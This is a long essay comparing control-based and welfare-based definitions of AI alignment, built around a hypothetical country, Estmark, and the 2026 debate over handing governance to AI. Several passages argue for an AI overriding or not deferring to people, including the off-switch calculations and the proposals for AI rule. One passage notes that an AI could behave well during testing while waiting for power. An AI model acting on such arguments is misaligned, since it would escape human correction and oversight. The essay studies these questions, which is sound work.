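Measuring how much an outcome reveals about people's goals doesn't solve the problem either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that, 90% of the time, delivers whichever of two goals a person pursues. If someone swaps the wiring so that pursuing either goal can only bring about the other, an observer still learns 0.9 bits about what the person wanted, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. The simple measure, $c$, does register the swap, falling from 0.9 to −0.9.

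All these measures are harder to use when many people are involved. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that empowerment for a single agent doesn't extend directly to several agents who affect one another. One voter among five million has almost no influence on a national policy, even in a country where the vote decides everything. We can avoid this by treating the electorate as one agent, as $c$ does, but then the measure no longer shows how influence is divided among voters.

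### Did people ever have control?

Critics may reply that people never controlled their institutions, because lobbyists, officials and markets have always overridden voters. If so, people in Estmark haven't lost any control.

Supporters of a control-based definition can reply that control comes in degrees. Estmark started at 0.50, well short of full control, but its fall to 0.02 is still a large loss. The critic could answer that 0.50 is an invented figure and that the true value for a real country might be close to zero. If so, the definition implies that today's institutions are already failing, and its supporters should be prepared to say so. They could add that voting is only one kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues think that people have also had influence over institutions because institutions needed their work, for instance when workers went on strike. A country where votes counted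 for little could therefore still have been hard to run against its people's wishes. Estmark's people have lost that influence too, because AI systems do the work.

### Courts and central banks

People also give up control on purpose. In many countries, voters can't change next month's interest rate because the central bank sets it, so $c$ for that decision is about zero. Few people would call this disempowerment.

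Giving decisions to a central bank is delegation because people can still change the terms. A legislature can give the bank a different target, appoint new governors, or take the power back. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change objectives, rules and authority, and the concern arises when they permanently lose those ways. We should therefore calculate $c$ twice, once for the decision and once for the rules behind it. A central bank scores low on the first and, given a few years, much higher on the second. Estmark's health system scores low on both, because parliament changed the law and the hospitals still closed.

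Constitutional courts are a harder case, because they exist partly to stop majorities from getting their way. A constitution that people can amend only with a two-thirds majority, or by voting twice several years apart, makes control slower and harder without removing it. If a constitution puts something beyond any amendment, people have given up control over it. A supporter of a control-based definition can either count that as a small loss or make an exception for it.

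A country may also be able to revoke each delegation separately but not several together, so checking that each one can be revoked is not enough. If Estmark ordered its insurers to renew the contracts with small hospitals, that alone would not bring back the loans or the nurses. To reopen the hospitals, the country would have to take back several powers at once from institutions that rely on each other.

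### Whose control?

"Human control" could also mean control by a few people. We can calculate $c$ for any group, and it may differ greatly between groups. The insurer's board can tell its AI system to favour local hospitals and the system will obey, so the board's $c$ for the insurer's own contracts is close to 1. If one family owned all of Estmark's AI systems, humans would be fully in control of the country, even though nearly everyone who lived there would have no control over it.

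Helping one person can reduce another's influence even when nobody intends it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, making it harder for the rest of the team to organise their work. They trained AI assistants to increase one user's empowerment in small simulated grids that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the grids. The simulated people could not learn to resist or bargain, so these figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office or a country. But they do show that an assistant can serve its user faithfully while someone else loses influence, as happened when the hospitals closed in Estmark.

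One response is to give more weight to people who have little power. Heitzig and Potham do this when they add up power across a population, using a parameter that controls aversion to inequality. At a natural setting of 1, if two people each start with one yes-or-no choice, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's choice. However, large enough gains to two people can make up for that loss. Protecting one person against gains to a million others requires raising the parameter to about 20.

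A supporter of control can also specify that control must belong to all adults on equal terms, which rules out the family that owns everything. But the definition then relies partly on equality, which doesn't follow from the idea of control. A ruler who commands every AI system in the country has more effective control than any electorate is likely to have.

### A cruel regime that its AI systems obey

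Imagine that Estmark has a neighbour whose ruler decides to starve a minority. AI systems run the police, the food supply and the courts, and they carry out every order. A policy happens if the ruler orders it and doesn't if he forbids it, so his $c$ is 1. The systems are trying to do what he wants, so they are intent aligned, and an investigator could trace every death back to him. Only the tracking condition gives some grounds for objection, if we deny that a wish to starve people is a moral reason.

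A pure control definition treats human control as both necessary and sufficient for alignment, so these systems count as aligned even if the ruler's subjects would be far better off in Estmark. They clearly fail a welfarist definition.

Requiring control by the whole population would exclude the ruler but still allow the cruelty. Suppose every adult has an equal vote, 90% of them vote to starve the other 10%, and the AI systems obey. For the electorate as a whole, $c$ is again 1, because the victims voted too and the systems would have obeyed them if they had been the majority. To condemn this regime, supporters of a control-based definition have to add a specific condition about how people fare or what rights they have, and say what should happen when people use their control to violate it.

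## Would welfare last once control was gone?

Twenty good years in Estmark don't show that the next eighty will be good. If welfare eventually falls because people have lost control, a welfarist who looks far enough ahead will condemn Estmark too. The two kinds of definition would then conflict only over the good years and over whether control matters for its own sake. If welfare can last without control, they will conflict over Estmark permanently.

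### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, and that people keep them doing so in two ways. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and broadcasters need audiences. A government that let its people starve would lose its revenue and its army. It also relies on officials and police officers, who can refuse its orders.

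This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it, but AI could remove it. Once AI systems do a firm's work more cheaply than people do, the firm has no reason to pay them, and without wages they also have less influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits can balance its budget whether or not its citizens prosper, so it has less reason to give them a say.

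AI could also change which cultures survive. Until now, a culture whose ideas stopped people from working would have lost out to its rivals. If AI systems do the work, a culture can spread ideas that are bad for people and still thrive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, accepts this point but is otherwise sceptical of the gradual disempowerment argument.

The last step explains why people might not be able to use one system to repair another. Voters could tax AI companies to replace lost wages, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the laws they win then raise their profits further. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose influence irreversibly and eventually lack even the resources they need to survive.

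David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, summed up its argument in a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He doesn't expect welfare to fall straight away. He expects most goods and services to become cheaper and better, and thinks people might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. He sees the danger coming later, when that economy has doubled so many times that land or energy is scarce again. An acre that supports one family could then support millions of artificial minds, and a government might see the family as a waste of space.

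The argument predicts Estmark's twenty years of rising welfare indicators, but we would also see them if the argument were false, so they aren't evidence for or against it.

People might also lose the ability to notice and correct a problem. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that keep moving money and staff to whichever crisis is most visible. Analysts capable of longer-term planning leave, the institutions rely more on AI, and eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts for a real health ministry.

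All of this depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while hospitals still needed nurses and armies still needed soldiers, people would keep some of their influence.

### Would owners and voters let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. Somebody will own the machines, and if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between them could push wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax those wages at more than half. Owners don't need to understand the economy to stay rich, because they can have AI systems invest for them. People with money can also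 still pay for the culture they like.

The post makes a similar argument about political leaders. Only a few governments and AI companies would matter, and the people running them want to stay in power. With honest AI advisers, they would see the danger coming, and a few dozen people can strike a deal more easily than millions can.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that legal ownership may not bring real power. The British tax authority descends from bodies that have collected customs in the king's name since about the 13th century. Early kings could influence the taxes and spend the money, but today's king can do neither. Owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Another commenter explained that this dependence matters more when nobody has a job, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

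A third commenter thought the example of kings supported the opposite conclusion, because kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. On this view, the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

Kulveit also doubts that leaders control their institutions as fully as the post assumes. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, with the people nominally in charge approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which its citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

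The post's author guesses that AI disempowering everyone after researchers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe through misalignment. That may be right, but it would not protect most people in Estmark. If thirty owners kept full control of the country's AI systems, everyone else would depend for their welfare on owners who didn't need them. The reply shows why some people might keep their power, but it gives no reason to expect everyone else's welfare to last.

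Voters could address this while their votes still count. The post suggests that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income and would not have to win an argument about redistribution every year. The post also argues that a gradual loss of control leaves time to study the problem and respond, with help from AI. In Estmark, responding would have been easier in year five, before the human planners retired.

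Whether people would respond depends partly on whether anyone warned them. In the post's scenario, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings, and eventually even the companies' own staff have no honest adviser. The author found this more convincing than expected, but still thinks it unlikely to be a large risk. AI systems have to be truthful wherever people can check their answers, and that honesty may carry over to other questions.

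### Would AI that cared about people need any pressure?

An AI system that cared about people might look after them even if they did no work and had no vote, as parents look after a baby. In that case, the argument from need would fail. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* comes close to this position. It describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It also suggests that partly aligned systems would not stay only partly aligned for long, because millions of fast AI researchers could work on improving alignment.

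Kulveit replies by asking whom the systems are aligned to. In Estmark, each system serves its own operator, and patients gain because safe care happens to suit the operators. If safe care stopped suiting them, no system would have the job of looking after patients.

Suppose instead that every system in Estmark did care about the citizens. Operators would still replace each system with a newer version every few years, and people without effective control could not insist that the new version care about them too. That concern would have to survive every replacement, including those that AI systems carried out themselves. It might, but a small chance of failure each time adds up over a century.

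### How much a small risk matters

In one hypothetical society, people have no control over their institutions. Welfare is 130, but each year there is a 1% chance that the institutions permanently stop serving people and welfare drops to zero. In a second society, people have control and welfare is 100. Its institutions fail just as often, and welfare also drops to zero, but people fix them in five years on average. These numbers are invented, like those for Estmark.

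If $h$ is the yearly chance of drift, the society without control can expect an average welfare over $T$ years of

$$130 \times \frac{1-(1-h)^T}{hT}$$

The society with control goes 100 years on average before a drift and then loses five years, so its long-run average welfare is $100 \times 100/105$, or about 95. For simplicity, we use that figure from the start, although it understates the average for the first 25 years by about one point.

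Over 25 years, the society without control does better, with an average of about 116 against 95. Over 100 years it does worse, with about 82 against 95. The two averages are equal after about 67 years. The result depends heavily on the drift rate:

| Yearly chance of drift | No control, first 25 years | No control, first 100 years | With control, long run | Averages are equal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
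| 0.1% | 128 | 124 | 100 | about 560 years |
| 0.5% | 122 | 102 | 98 | 122 years |
| 1% | 116 | 82 | 95 | 67 years |
| 2% | 103 | 56 | 91 | 39 years |
| 5% | 75 | 26 | 80 | 22 years |

If the annual risk of losing the welfare gains were 0.1%, a welfarist could reasonably give up control for the sake of everyone now alive and their great-grandchildren, but at 5% that would be a bad choice within a generation.

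Nobody in the society without control would experience a welfare of 82. After a century at a 1% drift rate, there is a 37% chance that people still live at 130 and a 63% chance that welfare is zero. The risk is easy to ignore because welfare stays at 130 until it collapses. People who look 25 years ahead will prefer to stay without control, because their expected welfare over that period is 116, compared with 95 if they had control. If nothing has gone wrong after 25 years, their children face the same odds and will make the same choice. Even if each generation judges its own 25 years correctly, repeating this choice will probably lead to collapse within the century.

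Nobody knows the real drift rate. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, which is 1.6–2.1% a year if spread evenly over 75 years. But his estimate includes faster disasters, and he thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely get only partway before alignment fails or a quicker takeover happens. He also admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep a small share of the economy's income forever.

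That possibility matters because the example assumes that drift destroys all welfare. In an economy thousands of times larger than today's, even a tiny share could make people rich. If welfare after a drift were still 100 or more, the society without control would always have the higher average.

The example may also overstate the benefit of control, because voters can cause problems as well as be slow to correct them. If corrections took 25 years, the society with control would average 80 instead of 95. It would also average 80 if corrections still took five years but voters' own mistakes made things go wrong after only 20 years on average. In either case, if the society without control had a 1% drift rate, the two averages would be equal only after about 107 years.

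### What autocracies can and cannot show

Many people have lived under governments they could not change, and their lives went very well in some cases and very badly in others. South Korea grew quickly for decades under authoritarian rule before it became a democracy in the late 1980s. In China, a famine caused in large part by government policy killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, and the ruling party stayed in power. Sen has long argued that famines do not happen in functioning democracies, because a government that faces elections and a free press has to act before people starve.

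These cases fit the idea that control protects people mainly against the worst outcomes, but we can't estimate a drift rate from a few striking examples. The drift in the calculation is also permanent, whereas China's government changed course from the late 1970s and living standards rose enormously, even though voters still could not remove it. Autocrats die, their successors have different ideas, and all of them have needed a working population. AI-run institutions might have none of these reasons to change course.

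A further difficulty in comparing democracies with autocracies is that democracies could have healthier and richer citizens even if voting itself did little for their welfare. Duvenaud thinks that democracy spread because of competition between states, not moral progress. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. If he is right, states' need for people may have produced both the votes and the welfare. Keeping elections might then not protect people in a country that no longer needed them. Comparing today's democracies with today's autocracies would not reveal this, because both still need their people.

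The British aristocracy and monarchy are closer to Estmark in one respect, because they lost power and became less necessary. Duvenaud uses both as warnings. The landowners had every advantage before the Industrial Revolution, but they largely missed out on the new wealth and, as he understands it, ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. A welfarist could find the same cases reassuring, since most aristocrats still lived comfortably and Britain's monarchs have lived in palaces for generations without being able to choose a government. But they were a small group and cost little to support. An entire population would cost far more, particularly if land and energy became scarce.

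### The oil monarchies

States funded by oil revenue are a better test, because they can operate without taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares them to future states funded by AI revenue. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because such states have no incentive to look after them.

Saudi Arabia and Oman are both high-income countries. Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are also well off, and their governments provide extensive public services. Voters can't replace the ruler in any of these monarchies. These countries are the best evidence from human states that welfare can last for decades when people have little control and the state doesn't depend on their taxes.

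The record of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates is weak evidence of a low drift rate, because we chose these four countries for doing well. Suppose that each has gone fifty years without a permanent collapse in welfare. If each had run an independent 1% risk every year, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 13%. At a risk of 0.1%, it would be 82%. That makes the lower rate look much more likely, but the calculation leaves out countries that failed. Libya and Iraq also had oil and rulers whom voters could not remove, and both ended up in war. The four successes are also not independent, because these monarchies share a region, a main export and powerful foreign allies.

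The Gulf states also provide evidence against a simple version of the argument from need. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the Emirates and make up most of the population, but they receive far less from the state than citizens do. The economy could not run without migrants, though it could run without many of the citizens, so being needed as a group does not guarantee good treatment. A supporter of Kulveit's argument can reply that migrants have little bargaining power because employers can easily replace any one of them. But this doesn't explain why rulers are generous to citizens. The rulers may feel loyal to citizens, want their support or fear a revolt.

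The order of events may matter. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the money. A country that secured its people's control and their share of the income before AI took over the work might do as well. But Norway's government still needs its people for nearly everything except the oil revenue.

Oil monarchies depend less on their people because oil can replace taxes, but their rulers still need soldiers, police officers, officials and people to run the oil fields. In Iran, oil workers went on strike in late 1978 and cut off much of the shah's income. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. If AI systems ran the oil fields and the army, people could not cut off a ruler's income by striking or protect protesters by refusing to fight.

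## Should a wiser and benevolent AI be allowed to decide?

Suppose the institutions never turn against people, and the AI systems running them are benevolent, well informed about people's needs, and better at making decisions than any human government. If such a system overrules people for their own good without their consent, that is paternalism. Parents do this when they hide matches from a child, and governments do it when they require drivers to wear seat belts.

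Estmark is only partly a case of paternalism. Its voters lost their hospitals because separate systems served an insurer, a bank and a hospital group, and nobody decided to overrule the voters for their own good. A handover raises the question more directly, because people would be asking an AI to direct society on the grounds that it knew better.

### The case for letting it decide

Human misjudgement kills people. If Estmark has five million people, nine extra years each comes to 45 million years of life. If restoring effective control would take those years away, anyone who favours it has to explain to the people who would lose them why they should accept that. Wars strengthen this argument. Human governments started the Second World War, which killed more than fifty million people. An AI with no territory to win and no reputation to protect would have fewer motives for starting a war,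 and might be better at predicting how badly one would go.

The alternative to AI rule is government by real politicians, faults included. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Against Against Handover* by imagining a 2028 American presidential election with five candidates. Four are well-known politicians, and the fifth is Claude 10, a perfectly aligned future version of Anthropic's AI model. It cannot lie, has no wants of its own, consults people wiser than itself, and agrees with the voter on policy more than any other candidate does. Alexander expects readers to insist that it must have some hidden flaw, and asks how they would vote if it had none.

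He also thinks that if politics keeps getting worse at its recent rate for fifty years, it will probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. This is a guess, but even a much smaller risk would change the earlier comparison between a society with control, where welfare averaged 95, and one without, where welfare was 130 but there was a 1% chance each year of permanent collapse. That comparison assumed voters could repair anything that went wrong. If their society also faced a 1% yearly risk of a disaster they could not repair, such as a nuclear war, its average over a century would fall from 95 to about 60, compared with 82 for the society without control.

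Alexander argues that people who want to keep democracy may need to give AI some limited control to protect it. Once AI has replaced the workers and soldiers who could refuse to serve a tyrant, a president who commands the AI army can stage a coup at any time. If several officials must approve each order, they can seize power together. Voters could in theory approve every order, but Alexander doubts that anyone would set this up. He would rather have AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy and refuse orders to overthrow it, which means that supporters of human control would be relying on machines that disobey some human orders.

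### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority (*The Morality of Freedom*, 1986) gives the case for AI rule a philosophical basis. On his service conception, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A woman with diabetes, for example, has reason to control her blood sugar. If she controls it better by following her doctor's instructions than by working out each dose herself, the doctor has authority over her on that subject.

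Someone who defers to a wiser authority has to follow its instructions even when her own calculation comes out differently. If she obeyed only when she agreed, she would make all the mistakes she would have made alone. A defender of AI rule can make the same argument to citizens who want to accept only the AI's good decisions, because they would be using their own weaker judgement to identify them.

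But Raz's theory supports only a limited handover. Authority in his sense varies with the person and the subject. A government agency may have authority over most people on the safety of medicines, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than it does. An AI could similarly have authority on epidemics but not on religion. Raz also accepted that deciding some matters for ourselves is more important than deciding them correctly. Choosing a spouse is probably one of these matters. Supporters and opponents of AI rule disagree about whether governing a country is another.

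The theory also fits Estmark badly. Raz asks when people should follow directives, but the insurer's system never issued any to the voters. It stopped renewing contracts, and the hospitals closed. A good outcome can justify following advice or obeying a rule, but arranging matters so that people's decisions have no effect needs further justification.

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks that democracy is justified only by its results, including how well it protects people's rights. Voters exercise power over other people, and in his view nobody has a basic right to do that. They need to show that their power benefits those who live under it. If another system reliably produced more just results over the long run, we should prefer it. On this view, Estmark's voters had no claim to the power they lost, which was the power to close or save other people's hospitals.

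David Estlund replies to arguments of this kind that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" My neighbour may understand tax policy much better than I do, but that does not entitle her to my vote. Arneson can answer that it would if the stakes were high enough and she were reliable. Much of his case then depends on reliability, because an arrangement with excellent results but no means of correction may do worse over a long enough period than a mediocre one that people can repair.

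### Mill and Kant

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. He gave the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may hold him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But once he knows the danger, he may decide for himself whether to cross.

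This principle rules out an AI that forbids mountaineering to keep climbers alive. It gives much less guidance on hospitals, taxes or armies, which affect everyone. Mill discussed those in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he considered the claim that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He thought such a despot would need superhuman abilities, and he objected even to one who had them, because the subjects would be "a mentally passive people". People develop their judgement by making decisions, and they have little reason to think about public affairs they cannot influence.

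Mill's objection depends partly on a prediction that could be wrong. People in Estmark might use their judgement just as much at work, in clubs or in raising children. A benevolent AI that agreed with Mill might leave some decisions to people for practice, as a driving instructor does. But people may not learn much from these decisions if the AI quietly corrects them.

Mill also made an exception that should worry people who rely on him here. He thought despotism was legitimate for peoples he called barbarians if it aimed to improve them, and he spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could put all of humanity in the same category. Anyone who thinks Mill was wrong about India has a reason to distrust any ruler who decides its subjects are unfit to govern themselves.

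Immanuel Kant thought a paternal government would be wrong even if it made no mistakes. In a 1793 essay, he described a government that treats its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good or bad for them and must wait for the ruler to decide how they should be happy. He called this the greatest despotism imaginable. He held that each person may look for happiness in their own way, as long as they leave others the same freedom.

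However, Kant's target is rule that imposes a view of happiness, which leaves some room for AI government. An AI could keep the peace, enforce laws that a whole people could accept, and let everyone live as they liked. Kant would have less to say against that than against an AI that chose people's careers for them. (A different complaint is that people under a kind master are not free even if he never interferes, and it applies to both.)

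### When should an AI defer?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the person wants and thinks she judges well, it does best to wait, because it can learn about what she wants from her decision.

Suppose an AI health planner is considering a new treatment programme. With probability 0.6 the programme is good and worth +10, and with probability 0.4 it is bad and worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the planner goes ahead on its own, it can expect

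$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

If it defers to a person who always judges rightly, she approves the good programme and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If she errs with probability $e$ in either direction, it is

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 10(0.6 - e)$$

This equals 2 when $e$ is 0.4, so she can be wrong more than a third of the time and the planner still does better by asking her.

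More generally, if the AI's proposal is good with probability $p$ and people misjudge proposals with probability $e$, acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$ and deferring is worth $10(p - e)$. These are equal when $e = 1 - p$, so the AI should defer only if people misjudge proposals less often than it makes bad ones.

| Chance that the AI's proposal is good | Acting alone | Deferring to someone who is always right | Deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which acting and deferring are equal |
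|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

The calculation supports human control while AI systems are mediocre and undermines it as they improve. At 99%, the planner should ignore anyone who makes more than one mistake in a hundred, which is probably everyone. People who defend human control only because it catches errors therefore have a weaker argument with every better model.

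The model leaves out the possibility that the AI planner is overconfident. Suppose the planner believes its proposal has a 95% chance of being good when the true chance is 60%, and the person it could ask errs 20% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 4. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the mistake, because the probability it starts from is wrong. The person might notice the mistake if asked, but the planner acts without asking her.

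The model also leaves out learning. Suppose a person new to these decisions gets half of her first ten wrong, but only 10% of later ones. As before, each programme the planner proposes has a 60% chance of being good. Deferring to her is at first worth 1 point per decision, against 2 for acting alone, so the planner loses 10 points over the first ten decisions. It then gains 3 points on each later decision and is ahead by the fourteenth. An AI that looked only at the next decision would never let her start. The example puts Mill's point about practice in terms a welfarist can accept.

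Third, the model omits legitimacy, since it gives an outcome the same score no matter who chose it. If a competent patient refuses an operation that would save her life, a surgeon who operates anyway may score higher than one who respects her refusal, but most people would still say the first surgeon wronged her. We could subtract points for overruling someone, but the answer would then depend on how many points we subtract, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

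### The dispute over handover in 2026

These arguments became a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026. Alexander opposes successionism, the view that AI systems should replace humans or override their interests, and distinguishes it from handover. He presents five proposals, from weakest to strongest, and the table compares four of them.

| Proposal | What AI does | What people still decide | How they could take it back |
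|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Serves as an army loyal to democracy | Elections and laws | With difficulty, since the army would have to accept new loyalties |
| President Claude | Holds elected office | Who wins the next election | By voting it out |
| Parliament of Angels | Represents each citizen in votes on laws | Any issue on which they override their representative | By overriding it |
| God | Arranges the world as it sees fit | Whatever it leaves to them | Only if it lets them |

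The first name presumably refers to Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. That history is a warning as well as a model, because the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, saying it was protecting the state. Soldiers loyal to democracy, whether human or machine, have to decide what counts as a threat to it.

In the Parliament of Angels, each citizen trains an AI on their political views, for instance by writing essays or answering a questionnaire. The AI then negotiates with other citizens' AIs and votes as the citizen would if they were smarter and better informed and had thousands of hours to spare. Citizens can override their AI on any issue. If the overrides work, this proposal may satisfy a control-based definition of alignment better than most parliaments do.

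The fifth proposal removes that safeguard. In her essay *Handing over humanity* (11 November 2026), Ruxandra Teslo quotes Alexander's suggestion that people who have built a godlike AI, and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, should ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She takes this to be the version he favours.

Alexander does not want companies to rush towards handover. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause in AI development would be best, and he uses "Plan A" for a group of strategies that includes the pause plans in *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community. Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, a critical essay, describes the good ending of *AI 2040* as one where people have "gods as servants" and start spreading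 to nearby galaxies within two decades. Whether that ending is a handover depends on what happens when people ask the AIs for something the AIs think is a mistake.

The same essay objects to the whole debate about good and evil machine gods because the metaphor leaves out information people need. Estmark supports this objection, since it has thousands of systems working for different operators rather than a god.

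Teslo's strongest criticism concerns consent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to one. People would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. Someone who builds AI at a large company told her that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Her criticism is most damaging to Alexander's fifth proposal and less so to his second, in which an AI would have to win an election after a constitutional amendment allowed it to stand.

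Nobody knows how many people hold the view. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is higher inside AI companies. This is one writer's estimate for a community with no membership list, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published the essay. The figure would also depend on whether respondents had the loyal army or the god in mind. Williams adds that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public.

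Leaders at OpenAI and Meta have publicly rejected handing control to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in early November that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang also says that avoiding a handover probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

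The news site Axios then reported a different view inside Anthropic, according to Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. A company spokesperson disputed this and said Amodei had consistently supported human oversight.

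Amodei replied that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it decides better and faster than democracy. He doubts the claim, but says that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. In the post that NDTV Profit quotes, he says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He would use AI to help citizens find common ground, but leave the political decisions to people.

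The comparison with autocracy is more useful for judging an AI's legitimacy than its competence. Many autocrats govern badly because they want wealth, fear rivals and punish people who bring bad news. Alexander's hypothetical AI has none of these faults, so their record is weak evidence of how well it would govern. But if people have a right to govern themselves even when somebody else would do it better, that right holds against an AI too.

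Not everyone believes Amodei. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports his denial alongside two earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. In February 2026, speaking to the New York Times about cases where lives or safety are at stake, he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Neither remark proves that he wants AI to govern, because the first is a prediction and the second could refer to particular tasks, which he distinguishes from government in his reply.

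That separation is harder to maintain than it looks. Amodei contrasts AI "running the world" with AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Each AI system in Estmark also did a specific task, but together the systems overrode the voters. A person could sincerely oppose handing control to AI, approve each of these uses, and still end up in a country its citizens could not steer.

The companies also have reasons to sound opposed to ceding control. Yeni Safak reports that some of Anthropic's competitors privately worry that talk of it will provoke a political backlash, and The Straits Times notes that Amodei was writing a week after Anthropic's stock market debut. Their public statements are therefore weak evidence of whether the companies will hand over another decision when doing so would improve their products.

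The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also opposes handover, but he thinks most other opponents have avoided the hard part. "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," he writes in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He expects strong forces to push towards handover, and once a superintelligence exists, the known alternatives look even worse to him. One is that a small group could command it, the danger Alexander began with. Mowshowitz concludes that it makes little sense to keep trying to build a superintelligence if nobody can find a good plan even for an aligned one.

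In an essay published on 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

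This partly answers Mowshowitz, since people can more easily supervise a system that is only somewhat smarter than they are. But a limit works only if every leading company keeps to it, and Altman calls it "a high-level idea" in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Predicting text well is also not the same as being hard to control. OpenAI concedes in its essay that even a "perfectly aligned" AI may be beyond human control, which is a contradiction if alignment is defined in terms of control.

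### Could anyone verify that the AI was benevolent?

Alexander's fifth proposal starts only after people are convinced that the AI is aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever be sure. An AI that cares about people and one that is waiting for power would both behave well during testing. Researchers might learn to tell them apart by examining the AIs' internal workings, but they would need to trust that method before relying on it to let an AI run a country.

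Even a long record of good behaviour would be limited evidence that the risk of a permanent failure is low. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 1%, we would need about 300 years without a failure in one country, or three years in each of a hundred countries. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, the level at which giving up control looked like a good bet for several generations, we would need about 3,000 country-years. These figures assume that the trials are independent, which they would not be if every country used copies of the same system. They also assume that the AI would behave the same way after a handover, when nobody could correct it, as it did during the trials.

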